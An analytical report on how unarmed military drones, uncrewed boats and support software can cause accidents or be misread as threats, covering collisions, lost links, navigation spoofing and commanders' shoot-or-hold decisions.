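# Accident and Escalation Risks from Unarmed Military Autonomy: Surveillance, Refuelling and Logistics

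## What unarmed military autonomy is and how an incident becomes an escalation

Unarmed military autonomy is the use of machines or software to do military work other than applying force, such as surveillance, refuelling, transport and analysis, with little or no human direction. An unarmed machine can still collide with a ship, stray over a border after its radio link fails, or appear on radar much like the front of a raid. States that distrust each other then have to decide how to interpret the incident.

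"Uncrewed", "remotely operated" and "autonomous" mean different things, though people often use them as synonyms. An uncrewed craft has nobody on board. The Saildrone vessels that a contractor runs for the US Navy in the Persian Gulf are uncrewed, however they are steered. A remotely operated craft is steered by a person elsewhere through a communications link, as with the MQ-9 Reaper, a large American drone whose pilot sits in a ground station. If the link breaks (a "lost link"), the craft falls back on pre-set behaviour such as circling or flying home. An autonomous craft chooses its own actions within a task. For example, an autonomous ship might be given only a destination and decide for itself when to turn away from crossing traffic. The UN's shipping agency used much the same test in May 2026 in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, which counts a ship as autonomous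 if its technology is designed and verified to control actions without human intervention. An autonomous ship can still have a crew. According to the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, the new code covers both remotely operated and autonomous ships with people on board, but not warships.

These differences are hard to see from outside. Thomas Shugart's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists the mode of control among the things a rival state cannot readily verify. A captain who meets a drone at sea usually has no way of knowing whether anyone is watching through its camera. Some of the literature also blurs the differences. A paper on escalation in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, classes remotely controlled drones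 as "automated systems" and draws most of its lessons from them. Most of the well-known incidents involve remotely operated drones or crewed aircraft, so they are good evidence of how governments react to such craft but only indirect evidence about machines that act on their own.

The systems fall into three groups. Surveillance craft collect information about an opponent, work that armed forces call ISR (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance). Refuelling and supply craft pass fuel to other aircraft in flight or carry cargo by air, sea or road. The third group is software that analyses information for commanders. One example is Ukraine's Delta, which the London institute IISS described in a 2026 dossier on drones. Delta shows the positions of enemy and friendly forces on a digital map in near-real time, drawing on drone video, fixed cameras, satellite pictures, foreign governments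 and vetted reports from civilians. Junior officers can also see the map, so they can make decisions without waiting for headquarters.

### Hard cases of "unarmed"

An MQ-9 Reaper can carry missiles, but it can also fly reconnaissance missions without them. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in weapon systems*, which took effect in January 2023, excludes unarmed platforms from its rules, and a commentary by CNAS (2023) gives a surveillance drone that carries no weapons as its example. A Reaper without missiles fits that description for one flight, but it may carry them on the next. Its owner knows whether it is armed, but an opposing radar operator knows, at best, its track and the type of aircraft, so a careful opponent has to allow for missiles. Shugart thinks visual inspection could settle the matter for some uncrewed craft, but someone would have to fly close enough to look.

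A tanker is better understood as an unarmed aircraft with ambiguous movements than as part of a weapon. It carries fuel and no weapons, although bombers may be unable to reach a distant target without it. If everything a strike depends on counted as part of the weapon, runways and weather forecasts would count too, and the category would be too broad to be useful. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that a state can make itself safer without endangering others when defensive weapons differ from offensive ones, an idea that Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, applies to autonomous weapons. Tankers are not weapons, but they fail Jervis's test because the same aircraft refuels fighters on a defensive patrol and bombers on their way to a target.

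Software that finds targets for others to strike is the hardest of these cases to classify. A program that scans drone footage and marks a vehicle as a missile launcher leaves the firing to a person or a separate weapon. Yet CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from another Washington think tank, argues for treating the software "kill chain", the sequence that runs from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The argument is strong where staff approve nearly everything the program proposes, since the program has then in effect picked the target. The paper in The Forge cites reporting by the journalist Yuval Abraham that some of the most sophisticated systems have error rates as high as 10%, and that human supervisors miss many of the errors. But much the same software may be used to track cargo ships when no strike is planned, and calling it a weapon there would be odd. A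 workable rule is to call software unarmed as long as a person weighs its output before anyone uses force. The label becomes doubtful as that judgment is reduced to a click, and it does not fit a program that passes targets straight to a missile battery.

### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 monograph from the research organisation RAND, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one party considers significant. More violence is therefore not always escalation. The parties also need not agree on where the thresholds are, so a step that looks routine to one side can be escalation to the other. During NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners used cruise missiles on one air-defence target purely because the missiles suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian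 Serb leaders saw the new weapon as a major step up in the war.

In deliberate escalation, a government knowingly raises the stakes. Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917 is a standard example. German leaders hoped to cripple the British war economy and accepted the danger of provoking neutral states. The United States entered the war far sooner than they had expected.

According to the notes to Shugart's report, unintended escalation is accidental when an accident or unplanned incident sets it off, and inadvertent when a planned action has an effect that its planners did not anticipate. RAND's example of accidental escalation began on the night of 24 August 1940, when a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. RAND's example of inadvertent escalation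 is Korea in 1950. UN forces deliberately advanced north, having considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. Beijing had tried to signal that it would, but too subtly for Washington to understand, and China's entry brought two more years of war. Historians long assumed that the trigger was the approach to the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. Later work on Chinese records suggests that it was the crossing of the 38th parallel, much further south, so the threshold was hard to identify even in hindsight.

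Accidental and inadvertent escalation can be hard to tell apart. In August 1964 two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin defended themselves for hours against North Vietnamese attacks that never happened. RAND lists the episode as an accident, while Shugart's notes call it accidental in one place and somewhat inadvertent in another. Nobody had ordered a provocation and no equipment had broken, but the crews already expected an attack, and bad weather and false radar returns convinced them that one was under way.

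The distinction is still worth keeping because the remedies differ. Threats can deter a government from escalating on purpose, but not from taking a step that its planners don't recognise as escalatory. To prevent such steps, RAND recommends finding out and stating where each side's thresholds lie. Accidents mostly start at the front line, so the remedies are reliable equipment, training and clear rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may fire. RAND also counts as accidental the cases where subordinates act against their leaders' intentions. Software that follows its programming into a situation its commanders never imagined seems to belong there too. A single surveillance drone can be involved in all three kinds of escalation. It may lose its link and stray over a border, its planned route may lead an opponent to expect a raid, or that opponent may shoot it down to make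 a point.

### From event to answer

An incident becomes an escalation in four steps. An event occurs, the other side interprets it, the other side responds, and the first side answers. That answer is a new event, so the steps can repeat.

An incident escalated on 10 February 2018, according to an account in The Forge. An Iranian drone, which the account describes as armed, flew from Syria into Israeli airspace. Israel treated this as an attack, shot the drone down and bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, a crewed fighter, and Israel struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. The exchange stopped only after Russia intervened. The episode shows how an incident can escalate, but it provides little evidence about the risk from unarmed craft because the drone was reportedly armed.

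The chain can break at any step. The event may never happen, because crews, software or agreed rules keep two craft apart. The other side may recognise the event as a malfunction. It may be angry and still hold back from force, as China did in 2001 after one of its fighters collided with an American EP-3, a crewed surveillance plane, and the Chinese pilot died. The first side may choose not to retaliate, as in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane, also crewed. Or it may limit its response. In 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone with operators on the ground. President Trump ordered a strike but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, and the United States launched cyberattacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries instead.

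A string of harmless incidents in quiet times is weak evidence that incidents will stay harmless in a crisis, as some invented figures show. Suppose that in quiet times an opponent reads one event in five as hostile, responds with force to half of those, and meets a forceful answer half the time. Then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5 events in 100, go through all three steps. In a crisis all three figures rise together, because the same fear drives each of them. If they rise to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, about 38 events in 100 go through all three steps, nearly eight times as many, even though the machines are the same and go wrong no more often.

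### How rarely wars begin by accident

Very few wars, if any, have begun without somebody deciding to fight. The historian Michael Howard wrote in a 1984 essay that he had yet to find an accidental war in the historical record. The historian Geoffrey Blainey examined the origins of nearly every war from the seventeenth century to the twentieth and reached much the same conclusion. Quackenbush (2023), in *The problem with accidental war*, examines the usual counter-example, the First World War, and agrees with modern research that traces it to deliberate choices. Erik Lin-Greenberg, in CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), also finds few conflicts that broke out without policymakers' authorisation, and observes that rivals in a crisis often look for ways out.

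Pottinger and Turpin (2024) argue in *The Myth of Accidental Wars* that a mishap can be a government's pretext for war but never the cause. They also argue that American worry about accidents is itself harmful, because Beijing may have calculated that risky interceptions had little downside and might frighten Washington into flying and sailing less near China.

How much this settles depends on what "accidental" means. Howard says that starting a war is almost by definition a deliberate act, and on that definition history could not contain an accidental war. The record rules out wars that nobody chose, but not wars that leaders chose because they had misunderstood an incident. Tonkin is the hard case, because an attack that never happened helped bring the United States into direct warfare with North Vietnam. Pottinger and Turpin would presumably reply that the event was a pretext, and Shugart's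 notes say that the then defence secretary appears to have misled Congress to deepen American involvement. Even if it was a pretext, the false report made the decision easier.

The past may also be a weak guide. Shugart accepts that few major wars have started from close encounters, but argues that the danger between the United States and China is growing, because the side that strikes first in a naval missile war may win within minutes and because the two militaries have often not been talking. Wuthnow (2025), of the US National Defense University, warned in *The Greatest Danger in the Taiwan Strait* that a miscalculation could set off a war there even if Beijing never chose one. Neither argument overturns Howard's finding, because an incident can add to the pressure on decision-makers without taking the decision away from them. Escalation short of war, as over Syria in 2018, is much more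 common than war.

Unarmed machines can start an escalation, or make one harder to stop, in five ways. First, a collision, malfunction or lost link can cause an incident that nobody ordered. Second, the other side can mistake a routine flight or voyage for preparation for an attack. Third, the threshold for using force may drop, because governments will send a machine, or shoot one down, where they would hesitate to risk or take lives. Fourth, surveillance may expose the forces that an opponent relies on for retaliation. This would weaken crisis stability, the condition in which fear of an imminent attack gives neither side a reason to strike first. Fifth, faster sensing and planning may leave officials less time to decide what to do and to find out whether an event was a mistake.

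## How uncrewed ships and aircraft have accidents

On the evening of 10 August 2024, a 45-foot motorboat ran over a small uncrewed vessel on Lake Erie, about six miles from Monroe, Michigan. The vessel was a civilian research craft, a SeaTrac SP-48 that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) was using to collect water samples. It was about as long as the drone boats that the US Navy now buys, and unlike most military drone accidents, the collision led to a full public investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, published its findings in October 2026.

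### A craft that nobody sees

The SP-48 looks like a surfboard, and only about a foot of it stood above the water, in waves three feet high. Its fibreglass hull would have reflected little radar. According to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026), the motorboat was travelling at about 20 knots, roughly ten metres a second. Its operator, who had six decades of boating experience, never saw the SP-48. If he had spotted it at 100 metres, he would have had about ten seconds to identify it and turn.

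The private boat's operator had his radar mast folded down, as Swanson (2026) notes in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*. The rules do not require a private boat of that size to use AIS (automatic identification system), a radio system that many vessels use to broadcast their position. Accounts of the findings differ on whether AIS would have prevented the collision. The Maritime Executive writes that it would have revealed the research craft's position, but Schuler (2026), in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*, reports that the radar and AIS sets typical of local pleasure boats were unlikely to detect the craft.

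The research craft had no look-out either. It was in a mode called "adapted hold", in which it motored back to a preset point whenever it drifted outside a 150-foot radius. It could not assess nearby traffic or steer around it, so it relied on its pilot, who was working from home with the craft's navigation cameras off and could not see the water. The NTSB judged this monitoring insufficient for an area that pleasure boats use regularly. A more autonomous craft, with working cameras and collision-avoidance software, might have moved out of the way, so the collision is poor evidence against autonomy. The mistake was to supervise this craft so lightly when it could not avoid collisions itself.

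The impact threw the boat's operator to the deck, causing minor injuries, and jammed the wreck into one of the propellers. It did about $100,000 of damage to the boat and destroyed the research craft, which was worth about $186,000.

The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked the Coast Guard to set nationwide safety standards for uncrewed vessels, including visibility and collision avoidance, and to write them into federal regulations. It asked NOAA to make its craft visible enough to other boaters, to test whether boaters can detect them, and to match remote monitoring to each craft's actual autonomy, operating mode and location. It asked SeaTrac to redesign the SP-48 to be easier to see, as far as practicable. The Coast Guard has a work instruction for its own staff, *Oversight of Unmanned Autonomous and Remote Control Operations*, but two broader policy documents, in draft since 2020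 and 2021, were still unpublished when the NTSB reported.

A navy could adopt most of these measures for supply boats. It would be less willing to make a surveillance boat conspicuous, because an opponent could then avoid or seize it more easily.

A similar collision happened on 19 September 2025 in a wind farm off the English coast. According to the *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) by MAIB, Britain's marine accident investigators, the 22-metre *Iceni Legend* was on its way to a turbine when it collided with *X18*, a civilian uncrewed survey craft less than five metres long. *X18* sank. MAIB has not yet published its view of the causes. CHIRP, a confidential reporting scheme for mariners, appears to describe the same accident, without naming the vessels, in *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*. In that account, the crew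 were steaming into the glare of the sun and did not see the low craft. CHIRP thinks the conditions that day, chiefly the glare, were probably the main cause, but it also faults the crew, who seem to have relied on their eyes without checking radar and AIS properly.

A warship has better radar and more look-outs than either of these boats, so it would probably notice a small craft sooner, but its crew may still misjudge what the craft will do next. CHIRP's *Collision Regulations and autonomous maritime vessels* describes a large ship in the North Atlantic that detected two small uncrewed vessels from seven nautical miles away. The officers thought the second was drifting and altered course to give it more room. The vessel then sped up to about five knots and started across the ship's bow at close range, and the officers had to turn again at once.

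### Lost links and false positions

Radio and satellite links fail often enough that designers plan for it. On a typical remotely operated aircraft, if no valid signal arrives for a set time, the onboard computer switches to a stored plan. The aircraft may climb to try to regain contact, circle, or fly to a chosen point and then home. American drones can also change their transponder code to 7400, which alerts air traffic controllers to a lost link. The operator can do little except warn others and try to reconnect.

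An uncrewed aircraft that loses its control link follows a plan written before the link failed, perhaps hours before. A straight route home that was harmless at take-off may cross a border by the time the aircraft needs it. An uncrewed boat that stops when its link fails becomes a drifting obstacle, while one that carries on needs software good enough to avoid traffic by itself.

A drone's programmed response to a lost link can also fail. In August 2010 an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unarmed US Navy helicopter drone, lost its link on a test flight in Maryland, and a software fault stopped it from turning home. It flew 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control, about half an hour after the link broke. In 2017 a US Army Shadow, a small unarmed surveillance drone, lost contact after take-off in Arizona. More than a week later a hiker found it in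 Colorado, over 600 miles away. Both drones strayed inside their own country, so the consequences were slight. Near a hostile border, the same faults could have taken them into another state's airspace, and the Army could not have said where the Shadow was.

Navigation can fail even when the control link is working. Jamming drowns the faint signals from navigation satellites in noise, and the receiver then shows that it has no position. Falsified signals ("spoofing") are harder to deal with because the receiver goes on showing a position, but a false one. In June 2012 a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys spoofed a small helicopter drone hovering in New Mexico. The false signals made the drone appear to be rising, so the autopilot flew it downwards until a safety pilot took over. In 2013 the team spoofed the navigation of a large yacht in the Mediterranean from on board. The instruments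 showed a slight drift, and the crew's correction took the yacht off course while the chart display showed a straight line. Having people on board did not help because they were relying on the same instruments.

The usual back-up when satellite navigation is jammed is inertial navigation, which works out a position by adding up the craft's own movements, so small errors accumulate. A good aircraft system drifts by roughly one nautical mile an hour, and the cheap units in small drones drift much faster. Even with a good system, a drone patrolling five nautical miles outside a border could cross it after about five hours of jamming if it drifted straight toward the border, with nothing broken on board.

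### Confusion over who is steering

Many uncrewed craft pass control between software and people, or between one operator and another. In April 2006 a Predator B, an unarmed surveillance drone that the US border agency flew along the Mexican border, crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The pilot's console had frozen, so the pilot switched control to the neighbouring console, which a colleague had been using to work the camera. The lever that had adjusted the camera on that console now controlled the engine's fuel. It was in the position that cuts off fuel, so the engine stopped. The NTSB's probable cause included the pilot's failure to follow the checklist, which called for matching the levers on the two consoles before switching.

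Two US Navy tests in the summer of 2025 went wrong in a similar way. In one, on 23 June, a support boat was towing a drone boat in a southern California harbour when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports that the Navy command responsible said the drone had received an "inadvertent command", but did not answer when asked whether a person or a malfunction had sent it.

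In July, during a test off the same coast, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second drone boat hit it on the starboard side, rode over its deck and landed in the water beyond. The two boats came from rival builders, Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the collision as the first prominent accident of its kind. Boats of this type can carry weapons as well as sensors, but Reuters, which obtained the videos, mentions no weapons in either test. A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both mishaps came from a mixture of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. The Navy and both builders declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation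 Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the firms supplying the autonomy software.

Confusion can also arise between a drone's controllers and the people it is flying towards. In November 2013 a remotely operated target drone, with no warhead, hit the cruiser USS *Chancellorsville* during training off California, breaching its hull and causing minor injuries to sailors. The Navy took administrative action against the captain and three of the crew, but its report found that the shore control tower had also been slow to react, according to Claims Journal (2014).

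### One fault in many craft

Copies of the same program can all fail in the same situation, whereas human crews make different mistakes at different times. In February 2007 a group of American F-22s, which are crewed fighters, was flying from Hawaii to Japan. When they crossed the 180th meridian, their navigation and some other systems failed together because the software could not handle the change in longitude. The pilots followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii by eye, in good weather, but uncrewed aircraft would have needed some other way to get home. Programmers soon corrected the fault.

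Suppose a navy runs 20 surveillance boats and each has a 1% chance of going astray on any patrol. If the faults are independent, three or more boats go astray on the same patrol about once in 1,000 patrols. If all the faults come from one shared software error, all 20 go astray at once on one patrol in 100. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but 20 boats turning the same way look far more like they are following an order than a single boat does.

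Faults shared by many vessels may become more important as fleets grow. BlackSea was building dozens of its drone boats a month in 2025, according to Reuters, and one firm's autonomy software can run on several builders' boats.

### Whether accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Their parts interact in complex ways, so small failures combine as no designer expected and operators can't tell what is happening. These technologies are also tightly coupled, meaning one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add more parts that can interact.

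By this test the Lake Erie collision was an ordinary accident. Anyone could have foreseen that fast boats might endanger a nearly invisible craft with its cameras off, and the NTSB's remedies would probably prevent many repeats. The Navy's July collision is closer to what Perrow described. It involved boats from two builders, more than one layer of software, and a second boat that arrived while officials were still dealing with the first failure. Perrow also found that many ship collisions happened between vessels that would have passed safely if neither had turned. Each captain misread the other's intentions and steered into the collision. Software that predicts badly how people will steer could cause collisions in the same way.

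The political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's argument on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The rival view, drawn from studies of aircraft carriers and air traffic control, was that back-up systems, constant training and a strong safety culture can make dangerous work reliable. Nuclear forces should have been a good case for that view, yet Sagan found a series of close calls in the archives. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm. The alarm set off the wrong bell at an airfield in Wisconsin, and crewed interceptors with nuclear weapons began to move out for take-off before an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

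Sagan also describes a back-up that could itself have caused a false alarm. The US Air Force kept a crewed B-52 bomber near the missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that its crew could report whether the base was still there if contact with it failed. In January 1968 the bomber on this duty, which carried hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed a few miles away. If it had hit the base, it could have cut communications and made the accident look like an attack. Sagan found that the military often played down such failures and so learned little from them.

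None of these incidents caused a nuclear explosion or a war, and defenders of the reliability view can point out that somebody did stop the interceptors. Sagan thought luck played too large a part. The bombers and interceptors were crewed and armed, so the cases are little direct evidence about unarmed drones, but the point about organisations still applies. Operators of unarmed craft may have even less reason to investigate, because their accidents seldom kill anyone. CHIRP's *Unmanned survey vessel (USV) capsizes* describes a civilian craft that overturned after managers extended its mission for commercial reasons, despite the marine team's concerns about the weather. CHIRP asks whether the managers accepted the risk because nobody was aboard.

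### The case that automation reduces accidents

The main counterargument is that human error causes most collisions, and software does not get tired or distracted. Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), interviewed people for *Commercial Autonomous Ships*, and most supported the idea that the technology could reduce errors due to fatigue and make collisions less likely. For example, the pilot of a bulk carrier was on a personal phone call before it hit a towing vessel near Houston in July 2024, killing a crew member, according to NTSB's *Cellphone Use and Lack of Proper Lookout Leads to Fatal Vessel Collision* (2026). Seven sailors died in 2017 when the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship off Japan. The probable cause was the bridge team's failure to act early to avoid the other ship, according to gCaptain's *NTSB Issues Safety Recommendations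 in USS Fitzgerald Collision Investigation*.

The argument is sound but incomplete, because people still help operate a vessel that has no crew aboard. On Lake Erie the human failure was in the choice of monitoring, and at Nogales it happened at a console. Some of GAO's interviewees worried about passing control between software and operators, and others said it is not yet clear how developers would prove that uncrewed ships can reliably avoid collisions.

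Accident rates would be the best measure of risk, but useful ones are scarce. *US Navy reports highest number of Class A aviation, afloat mishaps* (Ceder, 2026) lists 16 aviation and 11 afloat accidents in the most serious category for fiscal 2026, the most in a decade. These totals cover the whole Navy, not just uncrewed craft. Without hours flown or days at sea, they can't show whether operations became riskier or just more frequent.

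An older Pentagon document, the *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Reliability Study* (2003), put serious mishaps per 100,000 flight hours at 32 for the remotely operated Predator, which can carry missiles, and 334 for the Pioneer, an unarmed reconnaissance drone, compared with about one for private light aircraft. Human error accounted for only 17% of the drone mishaps, against roughly 85% for crewed military aircraft, as people who expected automation to reduce that share had predicted. But engines, flight controls and radio links failed so often that the drones' total mishap rate was still far higher. Drones have become much more reliable since 2003, so these figures should not be applied to current models, but they show that a smaller share of human error doesn't necessarily mean a craft is safer.

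### When a navigation error becomes dangerous

On 27 October 1962, two days after the false alarm in Wisconsin, an unarmed American U-2, a crewed high-altitude reconnaissance plane, strayed over the Soviet Far East. Its pilot, Charles Maultsby, had left Alaska for the North Pole to collect air samples that might contain traces of Soviet nuclear tests. Compasses are unreliable near the pole, so he was navigating by the stars, but the northern lights made them hard to see. He took the wrong heading and flew over the Chukotka peninsula. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect him. Because of the crisis, the American fighters carried air-to-air missiles with nuclear warheads. Maultsby, almost out of fuel, shut down his engine and glided back to an airstrip in Alaska.

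Place and timing made this far more dangerous than an ordinary navigation error. Maultsby approached from the Arctic, the direction from which Soviet commanders expected American bombers. The American bomber force was one step below its highest state of alert, and on the same day Soviet troops shot down another U-2 over Cuba. Soviet radar operators could not reliably tell a lost aircraft from one making a last reconnaissance flight before an attack. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that the intruder could easily have been taken for a nuclear bomber. It probably helped that Maultsby was alone and soon turned away.

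Satellite navigation would make the same mistake unlikely today unless someone jammed it, and jamming is most likely in a crisis. Maultsby also worked out for himself that he was lost, partly because he heard Russian music on his radio. A drone with no link home would have only its stored plan and whatever checks its designers had included.

The drone that Turkey shot down on 15 December 2025 was a milder case. Yaylali (2025), in *Turkish defense ministry describes tricky shoot-down of wayward drone*, reports that the military spotted it approaching from the Black Sea and sent up F-16 fighters. He does not identify its owner or establish whether it was armed or under anyone's control. Turkey was not at war with Russia or Ukraine, which were fighting nearby, and its defence ministry only warned both sides to be more careful. The drone was hard to recognise because it was small and showed up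 poorly on radar. Turkish forces struggled to measure its height and speed, so they combined data from radar, cameras, electronic warfare equipment and early-warning systems to confirm its track. The ministry believed the drone had broken into very small pieces scattered over a wide area, and investigators were still searching for the debris three days later.

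## How an unarmed craft comes to be taken for a threat

A warship's commander rarely knows why an unfamiliar aircraft is approaching. Radar gives its course, speed and height, but a radio call may go unanswered. The commander may have only minutes to decide whether the aircraft is attacking.

### How commanders judge hostile intent

American forces follow standing rules of engagement that date from 2005 and are partly secret. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a manual for American military lawyers, sets out the public definitions. Forces may defend themselves against a hostile act, such as an attack, or against demonstrated hostile intent, which means the threat of imminent force. Imminent force need not be immediate. People at any level may make this judgment, using the facts they have at the time. They should try to calm the situation if time and circumstances permit, but the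 rules do not require it. Commanders have an obligation as well as a right to defend their units, so they can be at fault for waiting too long.

Read literally, the definition of hostile intent does not cover an aircraft that only watches. In practice, forces judge intent by behaviour, and the same behaviour can mean several things. Gaston (2017), a study of how states apply the concept, describes international forces killing Afghan civilians for coming too close to checkpoints or convoys, for running away when troops approached, and for tending irrigation ditches. If both approaching and fleeing count as signs of an attack, neither is much help in identifying who is dangerous.

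Liebhaber and Feher's *Air Threat Assessment* (2002) summarised studies of how US Navy air-defence crews judge whether an aircraft is a threat. The sailors, who had an average of three and a half years' experience in air defence, drew on 18 cues, though each typically used between 6 and 13. The most important were the aircraft's origin, its reply to an electronic identification signal, intelligence reports, its altitude, how close it was to an airline route, and its radar emissions. On a threat scale from 1 to 7, flying near a coast at 250 knots added 0.2 to an aircraft's rating, while flying there at 500 knots added 1.8.

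The sailors first guessed the type of aircraft, then checked the cues against that guess. They gave an aircraft a lower threat rating when it behaved as its supposed type should. The researchers found no sign that the sailors switched to a different guess when a cue did not fit. Instead, the sailors fitted the cue into their existing guess, and in about 36% of such cases they offered an explanation for it.

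The Navy had paid for work of this kind after two disasters involving crewed aircraft. In 1987 the crew of the frigate USS *Stark* failed to recognise an Iraqi jet as a threat, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. The next year the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people.

These cues work poorly for drones. A surveillance drone usually flies slowly, which should lower its threat rating, but many attack drones are slow too. A surveillance drone may also circle far from any airline route and not answer radio calls, which would seem odd to sailors who expect an airliner or a fighter.

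### Four things a commander may not know

A commander who knows exactly where an uncrewed craft is may still not know whether it is armed, whether a person is steering it, whether its behaviour was ordered or is a fault, or who owns it. Each of these questions affects a different part of the decision about how to respond, and answering one seldom answers the others.

A close look at a drone may reveal missiles under its wings, but it will not reveal explosives inside a drone built to crash into its target. Even an unarmed drone can be dangerous once fighting starts, because it can pass a ship's position to missile crews on shore.

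Warnings meant for crewed aircraft can fail against drones. Fighter pilots traditionally warn another aircraft by flying alongside it, which assumes someone is looking out of a cockpit window. A drone's pilot may not feel threatened by this and may not even be able to see it, according to CSIS's 2018 brief *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics*. That leaves few ways to remove the drone short of firing at it. A commander can also learn something about a crew's intentions when it ignores repeated warnings, but almost nothing when a drone with a broken link does the same.

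Whether a craft's movement was ordered or a fault is a separate question from whether a person is steering it. A person can unknowingly steer a craft off course, as the crew of a yacht did in 2013 when its GPS signals were spoofed, and a drone with nobody at the controls may be doing what its owner planned. A drone following a stored route home can look the same on radar as one heading for a target.

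Commanders need to know who owns an aircraft to know whom they can call and who will respond if they shoot. The owner of a small drone is often harder to identify than the owner of a fighter, because several forces may fly the same model and almost any ship can launch one.

A commander may be able to answer some of these questions in minutes by sending up an aircraft to look. Others take days of technical analysis, and finding out whether the craft was following orders or malfunctioning may depend on records that only its owner has.

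### A worked example

An example with invented figures shows how these uncertainties affect the decision. Suppose that 2% of the unidentified aircraft heading for a warship are attackers, and that the ship warns every aircraft. An attacker keeps approaching 90% of the time. A harmless crewed aircraft keeps approaching only 5% of the time, because its pilot usually notices the warning and has good reason to turn away. A harmless uncrewed aircraft keeps approaching 40% of the time, because its link may be down, or its operator may miss the warning or feel safe enough to ignore it.

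Suppose 10,000 crewed aircraft approach, and 200 of them are attackers. If 180 attackers and 490 of the 9,800 harmless aircraft keep closing, the chance that an aircraft still closing is an attacker is 180 in 670, or about 27%. If the aircraft are uncrewed, 180 attackers still keep closing, but so do 3,920 harmless aircraft, and the chance falls to 180 in 4,100, or about 4.4%.

The decision to fire also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that being hit counts as a loss of 1,000, and wrongly shooting counts as a loss of 500 if people are aboard and 20 if nobody is. If *p* is the chance of an attack and *C* is the loss from wrongly shooting, the average loss is 1,000 × *p* from holding fire and *C* × (1 − *p*) from firing. Firing has the lower average loss when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + 1,000), which is about 33% for a crewed craft and 2% for an uncrewed one.

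| | Crewed | Uncrewed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack after it keeps closing | 27% | 4.4% |
| Cost of wrongly shooting | 500 | 20 |
| Firing pays above | 33% | 2% |
| Decision | Hold fire | Shoot |

The commander holds fire on the crewed aircraft and shoots down the uncrewed one, even though its approach is much weaker evidence of an attack. About 96 of every 100 uncrewed aircraft the commander shoots down are harmless. Shooting still makes sense on these figures, because it leads to an average loss of 19 units, compared with 44 for holding fire.

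Warnings still help with uncrewed aircraft, because 60% of the harmless ones turn away. Once an aircraft has turned away, the chance that it was an attacker falls to about 0.3%, and the commander can leave it alone. Several proposals include a standard signal for a lost link, which could spare more harmless aircraft.

The results are sensitive to the assumptions. If the share of attackers rises from 2% to 3%, as it might in a crisis, the chance that the closing crewed aircraft is attacking rises to about 36%, and the commander shoots at that too. If the loss from wrongly shooting down a drone is set at 50 units instead of 20, the threshold rises to 4.8% and the commander holds fire. Governments have often reacted mildly to losing a drone, which is a reason to keep this figure low, but a commander cannot be sure of a mild reaction.

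The example also assumes that attackers are equally common among crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Where an opponent regularly attacks ships with drones, this understates the chance that an approaching drone is an attacker. If 10% of approaching drones were attackers, a drone that kept closing would have a 20% chance of being one.

Some evidence suggests that commanders set a lower bar for shooting at drones than at crewed aircraft. CSIS gathered former officials and military practitioners to discuss four invented scenarios. Most said at first that crewed and uncrewed aircraft would be treated the same, in line with US policy, which treats both as military aircraft. They later largely agreed that a naval commander in international waters would be more likely to shoot down an incoming drone than a crewed aircraft. This was an expert discussion rather than an experiment, so it shows what the participants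 expected commanders to do.

### The drone near the *Abraham Lincoln*

On 3 February 2026 an American F-35C fighter shot down an Iranian drone near the aircraft carrier USS *Abraham Lincoln*, which was in the Arabian Sea about 500 miles from Iran's southern coast. TWZ's *F-35 From USS Abraham Lincoln Shoots Down Iranian Drone* quotes the US military spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, who said that the drone, a Shahed-139, had "aggressively approached" the carrier with "unclear intent". He said it kept coming despite unspecified "de-escalatory measures", and that the fighter fired in self-defence.

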